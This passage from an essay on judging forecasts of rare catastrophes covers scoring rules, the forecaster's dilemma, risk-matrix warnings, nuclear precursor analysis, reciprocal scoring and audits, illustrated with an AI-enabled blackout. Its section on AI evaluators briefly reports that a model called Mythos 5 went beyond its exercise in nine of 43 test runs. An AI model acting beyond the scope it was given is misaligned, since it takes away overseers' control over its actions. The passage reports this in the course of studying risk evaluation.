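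A more sophisticated scoring rule would not shorten the wait. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for a given rate of false positives, the best test for choosing between two fully specified probabilities compares how likely the observed record is under each. The log score makes the same comparison. Lerch and colleagues used this theorem to explain why, in their simulations, scores designed to emphasise extreme events were generally no better than the ordinary log score at distinguishing good forecasts from bad ones.

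Serafini and colleagues recommend that judges be willing to give no verdict. In one of their examples, two forecasters put the probability of an earthquake at 0.1% and 0.033%, again a threefold difference, in each of 10,000 independent cases. The judges count the earthquakes and calculate a confidence interval for the expected difference in score, meaning a range of values reasonably compatible with the count. They name a winner only if the whole range favours the same forecaster.

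| True probability | Score | No verdict | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Log | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| 0.033% | Brier or log | 85% | 15% | Practically never |

The judges are very rarely wrong, but they usually can't decide between the two forecasts, even after 10,000 cases. Their test uses a confidence interval, which is stricter than calculating the odds between the forecasts because it allows for both being wrong. Ten earthquakes, the number expected at 0.1%, would favour the higher forecast by about 75 to 1 if one of the two had to be exactly right. But ten earthquakes in 10,000 cases are also compatible with a true probability as low as 0.05%, in which case the lower forecast would be better.

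### When many small risks can share a record

A forecaster who estimates many risks can build up a record faster than one who estimates a single risk. Suppose an institute publishes estimates for a thousand independent risks and puts each at 0.3% a year, while its critics put each at 0.1%. The chance that none of the events happens in a year is 0.997^1000, or about 5%, if the institute is right, and about 37% if the critics are right. A year with no events would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the critics by more than seven. On average, evidence of 20 to 1 would take about 2.3 years, compared with 2,300 years for a single risk, because a thousand risks provide a thousand times as much evidence each year.

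Unless the risks are independent, the judges have to allow for the connections between them. The thousand risks might be blackouts at a thousand power companies that all use the same control software. If the only danger is a flaw in that software, and attackers who found it would use it against every company, the chance of a year without a blackout is 99.7%, not 5%, because the thousand forecasts amount to one. Serafini and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method, since earthquakes cluster in time and space, and suggest a test that accounts for the links between cases. Forecasts about AI are likely to have the same problem, because many of them depend on what the same few models can do.

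The institute must also fix the list of risks before the period begins and keep every forecast it makes for those risks. If it could drop forecasts later, or add a risk after the event happened, the pooled record would reflect only its choice of examples rather than its skill at forecasting.

Even a proper pool tests the institute's estimates only as a group. The institute could be right on average because it overestimated 500 risks and underestimated the other 500. Pooling the 0.3% estimate for a blackout with estimates for floods and factory fires would show whether the institute tends to exaggerate small probabilities, but its methods for floods may have little in common with its methods for AI. The most useful pool contains estimates made in the same way, about events that do not share a cause.

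### A betting score that rewards the wrong forecast

Earthquake researchers have sometimes ranked their models with a parimutuel gambling score, which works like betting at a racetrack. Each forecaster bets one unit on every case, divided between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" according to their forecast. The bets on the correct outcome then share the pot. If forecaster i gives probability pᵢ and the average of all the forecasts is m, the forecaster's profit is

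pᵢ / m − 1 after an earthquake, and (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − m) − 1 otherwise.

The method lets researchers compare forecasters who covered different areas, because a forecaster can sit out some of the bets. But Serafini and colleagues proved that it is improper with three or more forecasters. If the true probability is q, the expected profit is

(pᵢ − m)(q − m) / (m(1 − m)).

When the average forecast is too high, q − m is negative, so a forecaster can expect to earn more by forecasting further below the average, even if that means going below the true probability. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and three forecasters say zero, 0.1% and 0.5%. The average is 0.2%, and the forecaster who says zero can expect twice the profit of the one who is right. When the average is too low, forecasters can expect to earn more by exaggerating the probability. Serafini and colleagues warn that officials who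 chose a model using this score could raise needless alarms or give false reassurance.

The score is proper when exactly two forecasters bet against each other, because its expected value is then proportional to the difference between their Brier scores. But researchers can still misuse it by pairing each model with a fixed reference forecast and comparing the profits. With the 10,000 cases described above, a true probability of 0.1% and a reference forecast of 0.5%, this method picked a forecast of 0.033% about a third of the time and almost never picked the correct one.

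### The forecaster's dilemma

Judges who apply a proper score only after disasters can also end up rewarding exaggerated forecasts over honest ones. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. It is how the "extremist" beat the honest forecaster in the simulation described at the start.

Suppose a judge scores forecasts of a yes-or-no event but ignores quiet years. A forecaster who gave a catastrophe probability p then receives a log penalty of −ln p if it happens and no penalty otherwise. The forecaster can avoid any penalty by saying 100% every year, whatever they believe. Lerch and colleagues found the same effect with forecasts that gave a probability for every possible outcome.

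The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. In the simulations, the honest forecaster still scored best on the extreme cases if the available information was good enough. Warnings of rare catastrophes usually depend on weak information, so people should especially avoid grading them on extreme cases alone.

Judges who care mainly about extremes can restrict which questions they grade, rather than which occasions. For rainfall, they could grade the forecast probability of exceeding 100 mm, 110 mm and every higher amount every day, wet or dry. With a score of this type, the honest forecaster in the simulation had a penalty of 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. A forecaster who knew only the long-run averages had a penalty of 0.019, close to the honest one's, so even a fair score may reward skill only slightly.

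Judges may also group cases by what the forecaster said. For example, they could collect every occasion on which an institute gave a probability of about 0.3% and check whether the event followed in about three cases per thousand. This grouping is fair because the forecaster chose the number before anyone knew the outcome.

### Taggart's remedy for single-number forecasts

Some forecasters publish a single number, such as 30 mm of rain, without probabilities. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) presents a way to grade such forecasts with an emphasis on extremes. Lerch and colleagues had seen no obvious way to do this.

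He first showed how forecasters could exploit simpler grading methods. Suppose a weather agency wants to know whether system B is better than system A at forecasting at least 20 mm of rain in an hour. If the agency grades only the hours when that much fell, B's developers would score best by always forecasting the amount they would expect if they knew at least 20 mm would fall. If it grades only the hours when A forecast at least 20 mm, A's developers can avoid any comparison by forecasting 19.9 mm whenever they expect more. An AI developer could similarly keep its estimates just below the level at which outsiders review them.

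Taggart's remedy is to grade every hour but split the squared error into two parts, one for rainfall below 20 mm and one for rainfall above it. Each part on its own encourages forecasters to report the average amount they expect. If x is the forecast, y is the actual amount and a is the dividing line, the part for heavy rain is:

| Forecast and outcome | Penalty for the upper part |
|---|---|
| Both below a | 0 |
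| Both above a | (x − y)² |
| Forecast below a, outcome above | (y − a)² |
| Forecast above a, outcome below | (x − a)² + 2(a − y)(x − a) |

This works well for rain but is little help with very rare catastrophes. Suppose there is a 0.3% chance of a ten-day blackout and otherwise no blackout at all. An honest forecaster should expect an average length of 0.03 days, or about 43 minutes. A forecaster who puts the probability at 0.1% should expect about 14 minutes. If the dividing line is a week, both forecasts are far below it, so both forecasters get the same penalty from the table whatever happens. Evaluators of rare catastrophes therefore need to publish probabilities if they want people to be able to tell their forecasts apart.

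### Scoring a warning level

Many agencies issue a colour or level as well as a probability. They often choose the warning level from a risk matrix, a grid in which events further to the right are more severe and events further up are more likely. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) sets out how to grade such warnings properly.

One example is a warning service for heavy rain in Sydney. The forecaster rates the chance of more than 100 mm, 150 mm and 200 mm in 24 hours, each as "unlikely" (below 10%), "possible" (10–40%), "likely" (40–70%) or "very likely" (70% or more). Each combination of amount and likelihood has a colour in a grid, and the agency issues the most serious colour the forecaster has selected.

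The categories overlap on purpose, so more than 200 mm of rain also counts as more than 100 mm. Without the overlap, a forecaster who saw a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain could issue no warning because each was "unlikely", yet would issue one for an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. AI developers who rate several routes to a catastrophe separately could make the same mistake. Eight routes with a yearly risk of 0.04% each might all look negligible, but together they come to about 0.3%.

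The judges grade a forecast against each of three boundaries, 10%, 40% and 70%. At a boundary t, the penalty is t if the forecast was above t and the event did not happen, and 1 − t if the forecast was below t and the event happened. A forecaster who believes the probability is q therefore expects a penalty of t(1 − q) for going above the boundary and (1 − t)q for staying below it. Going above has the smaller expected penalty whenever q is greater than t, so reporting q minimizes the expected penalty at each boundary.

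In the example, the forecaster put the chance of more than 100 mm at 66%, and the agency issued an orange warning, the second-highest level. In the end 136 mm fell.

| Rain in 24 hours | Forecast | Did it happen? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 mm | Likely | Yes | 0.3 |
| More than 150 mm | Possible | No | 0.1 |
| More than 200 mm | Possible | No | 0.1 |

The total penalty is 0.5. A forecaster who had called all three "unlikely" would have been below every boundary for the event that happened, for a total penalty of 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8. Taggart and Wilke also define a "warning score", which counts only the boundaries where the colour changes and gives more weight to the more serious ones. With their illustrative weights, the first forecaster gets 0.8 and the second 1.5.

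In a test of the warning score on a million simulated days of a heat-warning service, a forecaster who followed the rules had an average penalty of 0.0333. Two others with the same information got 0.0350 by warning too readily and 0.0352 by warning too reluctantly. A forecaster who never warned got 0.2267. The score ranked all four sensibly, but the first three penalties were so close that a judge would need a long record to tell those forecasters apart.

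The choice of weights can also change which forecasting system scores better. When Taggart and Wilke graded rainfall forecasts for Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which struck Queensland in December 2023, an Australian system scored better than a European one with one set of weights and worse with another. They advise agencies to fix the weights before grading any forecasts and preferably to tell forecasters what the weights are.

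### Resetting the boundaries for catastrophes

A catastrophe with a yearly probability of 0.3% would never trigger a warning in the Sydney system. Anything below 10% is "unlikely", which is the lowest row of the grid and always means no warning. Forecasts of 0.1%, 0.3% and 9% would therefore all result in no warning and get the same score.

Taggart and Wilke had a good reason for this rule. On the UK Met Office's grid, some events in the lowest row get a yellow warning. Since there is always some chance of severe weather, anyone who took the grid literally would issue a yellow warning every day, though the Met Office doesn't do this in practice. Someone evaluating catastrophe warnings can keep the rule but needs much lower boundaries.

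Taggart and Wilke's own formula provides them. If a false alarm costs F and a missed event costs M, the boundary should be

F / (F + M).

In the example of a town beside a river, residents thought missing an extreme flood would be four times as bad as a false alarm, so the boundary was 20%. If a precaution removes a risk completely, F is its cost and M is the loss it would have prevented minus that cost, so the formula gives the cost-loss ratio.

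For the $1 trillion blackout, the four precautions considered earlier pay above 0.02%, 0.08%, 0.25% and 5%. If the evaluator uses those as the boundaries, only the lowest row, below 0.02%, means no warning. The old estimate of 0.1% is above two boundaries and the new one of 0.3% is above three, so the warning rises by one level. With equal weights, the penalties are:

| Forecast | Quiet year | Blackout |
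|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 1.9475 |
| 0.3% | 0.0035 | 0.9500 |

The two forecasts now lead to different actions and get different scores. The actions differ only in the third precaution, rebuilding the links between office and control networks, which costs $2 billion a year and would remove 80% of the risk. People who follow the higher forecast rebuild the links, and spend $2 billion unnecessarily if nothing happens. If people follow the lower forecast and the blackout comes, they are $798 billion worse off than if they had rebuilt. Judges could weight penalties by such amounts, so that the penalties measured money lost through bad advice.

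This system would always have some level of warning in force, since even 0.1% is above the lowest two boundaries. That would be a nuisance in a public weather service, but it suits precautions such as spare equipment, which grid operators should keep all the time.

### Where scoring breaks down

The log score's penalty has no upper limit, so one event can dominate a record. A single catastrophe raises the score of a 0.3% annual forecast relative to a 0.1% forecast by as much as about 550 quiet years lower it. Forecasters who move closer to 0% or 100% also risk a large penalty for a small gain. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns that moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if they are right and lowers it by 2.3 if they are wrong.

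Some judges limit the penalty by treating every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, but only when the event happens. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that the log score is then no longer proper. Anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.27% gets a better expected score by publishing zero. In the running example, the critic would therefore do better to publish zero than 0.1%, while the evaluator would still do slightly better to publish 0.3%. It would be safer to forbid forecasts below some very small number, such as one in a million, and apply the ordinary log score to the rest. A forecaster who believed in a smaller probability would then do best to publish the minimum.

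Mistakes in recording outcomes can affect scores more than the quality of the forecasts does. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.01%, but officials record the wrong outcome in one case out of a thousand. The records will then show the event about 0.11% of the time, so a forecaster who wants a good score has an incentive to publish 0.11% instead of the true chance. An evaluator can reduce this problem by defining the catastrophe clearly enough that officials can easily tell whether it happened.

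Proper scores also give forecasters only a weak incentive to report honestly. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a contract for an earthquake forecaster with the same aim. Each year the forecaster receives the usual fee multiplied by 1 − p. If the earthquake happens, they also lose the fee multiplied by −ln p. With a fee of $100,000, a forecaster who believes 0.3% but publishes 0.1% would give up only about $130 a year on average. Fear of looking alarmist could easily outweigh that. If the earthquake happened, even a forecaster who had honestly published 0.3% would owe $581,000, which few people could pay.

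A prize for the best score would be worse than a small fee, because rewards encourage honesty only if they are proportional to the score. MacKay points out that contestants who are slightly behind near the end of a tournament have a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts. With a rare catastrophe and a yearly prize, forecasters could gain an advantage without gambling, by understating the risk. If the risk is 0.3% a year, then in 99.7% of years a forecaster who says zero beats one who says 0.3%.

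Forecasts are hardest to score when the catastrophe would leave nobody to score them. Forecasters then receive a penalty only in the years that people survive, and under either score they can avoid any penalty by publishing a probability of zero. This is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma, in which judges who look only at disasters reward constant alarm. No change to the formula can fix this, because every formula of this type needs someone to record both outcomes. For these risks, people would have to grade forecasters on something they can observe while alive, such as lesser events or other experts' forecasts.

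## Evidence for judging a warning when no catastrophe occurs

Meltdowns at commercial nuclear power plants are too rare to show which plants are safe. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five reactors that have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore studies lesser incidents and calculates how close each came to a meltdown. People judging a warning about AI could likewise study lesser incidents and calculate how close each came to a catastrophe. They could also check whether forecasts of early signs came true, compare the evaluator's estimate with other forecasters' or have outsiders review the reasoning.

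### How close an incident came to a meltdown

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor here is an incident that would have damaged the reactor's core if more things had gone wrong. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, describe the method as calculating the "remaining distance" to core damage.

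NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plant operators report safety incidents, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, analysts adjust a computer model of the plant to match what failed. If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the chance that the disruption would lead to core damage. If equipment was broken but had not yet been needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. When both happened, they use the higher figure.

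| Chance of core damage | What NRC calls the incident |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which NRC reports to Congress |

The latest significant precursor on the NRC's list occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In February 2002 its owner found that leaking coolant had corroded a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only the stainless steel lining still held the coolant in across about 16.5 square inches of the lid. The owner later discovered that debris could block the emergency cooling system in an accident.

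The lining never burst, but NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated that these faults had added 0.6 percentage points to the chance of core damage over one year. Most of that came from a single sequence of failures. NRC put the chance of a large leak during the year at 3%, compared with a normal figure of 5 in a million. If the leak happened, debris had a 20% chance of blocking the cooling system, and there was then an 80% chance that operators could not keep it working. The chance of all three is

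0.03 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.0048, or about 0.5%.

A year without a meltdown was still more than 99% likely, so the fact that none occurred was almost no evidence that the plant had been safe.

The NRC took nearly three years to finish this analysis, and much of it depended on judgement. Experts had to estimate how large the cavity had been a year before anyone found it. When the analysts varied their assumptions about the debris, the result ranged from roughly 0.5% to nearly 10%.

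The number of precursors can also be a poor measure of the total risk. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 in the decade to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the risk.

The method's main weakness is that analysts can only calculate how close an event came to an accident they have imagined. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the plants' own risk models had missed 30% of the non-negligible American precursors between 2000 and 2010. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread the symptoms. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) notes that few engineers would have believed this possible beforehand. With hindsight, the academy counts every earlier case of a valve sticking open as a precursor to a possible meltdown.

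In the blackout example, a precursor would be an attack that reaches a grid operator's control systems without causing a long blackout. The evaluator's chain gives each such attack a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe, and implies one attack about every 17 years under the new estimate and every 50 years under the old one. Someone counting these attacks could expect evidence of 20 to 1 in about 116 years, compared with 2,300 years for counting blackouts. That is still far too slow, so the evaluator would need to include more common incidents, such as attacks on small companies.

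AI evaluators also have no equivalent of NRC's plant models. The UK AI Security Institute could report that Mythos 5 went beyond its exercise in nine of 43 runs, but nobody could calculate how likely those runs were to end in catastrophe.

### Why near misses reassure people

People may feel safer after a near miss even when they should be more worried. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers tend to count an event as a success if luck prevented a failure. In one of their experiments, two groups saw the same data about failures, and the group that also read about earlier near misses made riskier choices.

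Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

A near miss can reasonably make people feel safer if it shows that a safeguard works. Suppose people think the blackout estimates of 0.1% and 0.3% a year are equally likely, so their average is 0.2%. If they are sure that 5% of attacks on control systems cause a long blackout, an attack that causes none should raise their average to about 0.25%, because it suggests that such attacks are more common than they thought. But if they thought the last defences were equally likely to fail 5% or 50% of the time, their average would start at 1.1%. The same attack would then lower it slightly, to about 1.0%, because the evidence that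 the defences work would outweigh the evidence that attacks are more common.

A near-miss report should explain what prevented the disaster and how likely that was to work. In 2011, the tsunami that caused the Fukushima meltdowns also flooded a second plant about 10 kilometres away, Fukushima Daini. Wheatley and colleagues say the second plant avoided disaster because of outstanding work by the staff and the survival of a single outside power line. The official scale for nuclear events runs from 0 to 7 and gives a near miss at most a 3, even if the event had a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 accident. Since each level is about ten times as serious as the one below, Wheatley and colleagues calculate that the expected harm would justify a 6.

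### Forecasting indicators in advance

An evaluator can get evidence much sooner by forecasting an indicator, an event that is more likely under one estimate than the other. For the blackout, the indicator might be an attack in which someone uses an AI model to reach the control systems of any electricity, gas or water company. Before a six-month period begins, the evaluator states how likely such an attack is during that period under each estimate. Suppose the probability is 60% if the yearly risk of the blackout is 0.3%, and 20% if the yearly risk is 0.1%.

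| | If 0.3% is right | If 0.1% is right | Odds in favour of 0.3% | A listener who began at 50% | A listener who began at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 60% | 20% | Triple | 75% | 25% |
| No incident | 40% | 80% | Halve | 33% | 5% |

If no incident of the kind named as an indicator occurs, that counts against the evaluator's warning. The evaluator therefore has to record beforehand how probable such an incident would be if the warning were right and if it were wrong. Without those probabilities, the evaluator could call an incident proof and dismiss its absence as meaningless.

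If the higher estimate is right, about eight independent indicators like this one should together favor it by 20 to 1. With one indicator every six months, collecting eight would take four years.

The calculation is accurate only if the two probabilities are, and nobody can check those directly. People may also mistakenly choose an event that both sides expect. If a news report of AI-assisted fraud is 99% likely under the higher estimate and 98% likely under the lower one, seeing such a report gives people almost no reason to favor either estimate.

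A change in reporting can be more misleading because the indicator still looks informative. Once New York's reporting rules take effect in January 2027, the public may hear about incidents that would once have stayed secret. Suppose this raises the chance of learning about an attack to 90% if the higher estimate is right and 70% if the lower one is. Learning about an attack should then multiply the odds that the higher estimate is right by only about 1.3, moving an undecided listener from 50% to 56%. An undecided listener still using the old probabilities would move to 75%.

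The evaluator must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. The estimate rose to 0.3% because a model passed a test of its ability to guide attackers through a control network. If the model passes a nearly identical test in March, that mostly confirms the first result and provides little evidence about whether real attackers will use the ability.

People who disagree about a warning should choose the indicators together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 forecasters and specialists tried to do this. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for the questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Indicators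 may work better for the blackout, because that dispute is mainly about what one model can help attackers do.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Judges can also score forecasts immediately by comparing them with other people's. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters with good records into two separate groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If they expect the other group to work hard and aim for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

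Karger and colleagues tested whether this incentive works as well as a score based on outcomes. They analysed forecasts by 1,284 people on ten short-term questions, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group could win prizes for a good Brier score, and another for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group received no reward for accuracy. In the table, a lower number means a smaller error.

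| Group | Median error, standardised |
|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 |
| Reward for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Reward for a good Brier score | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

The two rewarded groups did about equally well on this measure, which used each person's middle estimate. The Brier group did somewhat better on a second measure, which also included each person's high and low estimates. The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but its questions were about ordinary events, for which people could consult plenty of data.

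In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams didn't communicate but ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was still too low, at 280,000 when the actual number was just under 379,000, and reciprocal scoring can't penalise an error that both teams share.

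It can also penalise someone for knowing more than everyone else. Suppose the evaluator has seen a confidential test and believes the risk is 0.3%, but expects the other group to say 0.1%. The evaluator will get a better score by saying 0.1%, which would suppress the kind of warning that people most need. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 forecasters who responded admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they said the differences were small.

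Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A large team won't help if the fact is secret. In that case, the evaluator should ask both teams for their estimates before and after showing them the test results. The change would indicate how much the evidence should worry an informed outsider.

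Some of the related methods known as peer prediction give unpopular views a better chance. In Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", people give their own answer and predict what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If experts expect 15% of their colleagues to say that the risk has risen, and 30% do, that answer scores well although most experts reject it. The method relies on assumptions about how people form their beliefs, and it can't reveal a danger that none of the experts has noticed.

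### What the tournament has shown so far

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody could settle for decades. Its 169 participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what other participants would say. Those who were better at predicting others tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This might mean that the better forecasters were less worried, or that people with unusual views find it harder to guess what everyone else thinks, so I wouldn't treat it as evidence that the risk is low.

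By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 short-term questions out of the tournament's 172. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that specialists did better on four questions about AI's performance on tests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the specialists had given the actual results a probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

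Rewarding people for matching the superforecasters on those four questions would have encouraged them to underestimate AI progress. Forecasters with good general records can still reach a poor consensus about AI, so a panel that judges AI warnings should include people who forecast AI progress well.

The panel could also help with the other methods. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) suggests testing how well forecasters predict which questions their peers will find most informative and which explanations most insightful. An evaluator could use such ratings to choose indicators.

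### Auditing the reasoning

Outside auditors can also check how the evaluator reached the estimate, preferably before an outcome can influence them. They could first make their own estimate from the evidence, without seeing the evaluator's number or name. Then they could check each step of the evaluator's calculation and explain any difference between the two estimates. If the audit must wait until years later, the organisers could remove names and dates and mix the warning with others, some of which preceded a disaster.

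NRC's reviews of precursors are a useful model, although its analysts know that no meltdown occurred. A second analyst and a manager check every evaluation. If the incident counts as a precursor, the plant's owner normally has 30 days to comment on the assumptions. The owner knows the plant best but would prefer a low risk estimate, so it matters that NRC makes the final decision and publishes the analysis. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed METR's review of its August rating.

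A clean audit is stronger evidence if the auditors are good at finding mistakes. Suppose 30% of such analyses contain a serious mistake. If auditors catch 70% of these and never object to a sound analysis, a clean audit lowers the chance of a mistake to 11%. If they catch only 30%, perhaps because they share the evaluator's training and assumptions, it lowers the chance only to 23%. The organisers can measure how many mistakes auditors catch by planting errors, as Murray and colleagues did when they gave an expert three false probabilities.

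Planted errors can only test for mistakes that somebody has thought of. An auditor can confirm that an estimate of 0.3% follows from the evidence and still overlook a route to disaster that the evaluator missed. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, most nuclear engineers would probably have approved an analysis that ignored the possibility that operators would misread a stuck valve.

### A record to file on the day of the warning

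All four methods work better if people can see exactly what the evaluator believed at the start. The evaluator should therefore file a record with an outside body on the day of the warning. For the blackout, with invented details, it might contain:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.3% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will black out a large country for more than a week in 2027; range 0.05% to 2%. The estimate for 2026 was 0.1%. |
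| Evidence | A model passed a test of guiding attackers through a grid's control systems. We think it had a 90% chance of passing if it has this ability and 10% if it doesn't. The full calculation is attached. |
| Indicators | By 30 June 2027, attackers use an AI model to reach the control systems of any electricity, gas or water company. The chance is 60% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 20% if it is 0.1%. |
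| Dissent | Two of our seven analysts would keep the estimate at 0.1%, because the test network was simpler than a real one. |
| Review date | 1 July 2027 |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Outside testers confirm that safeguards prevent attackers from using the model this way. If they find that it never had the ability, we will publish a correction. |

The entry on dissent lets people judge the dissenters too and gives testers something specific to investigate. If the model fails on a more realistic test network, the two analysts were probably right to doubt the first result, whether or not a blackout ever happens.

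Some of the evidence may be too dangerous to publish. The evaluator can give it to the outside body in confidence and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered. Auditors who later receive the file can then check that it is the original. If the evaluator changes an estimate or adds an indicator, it should record the change as a dated addition and leave the original entry in place.
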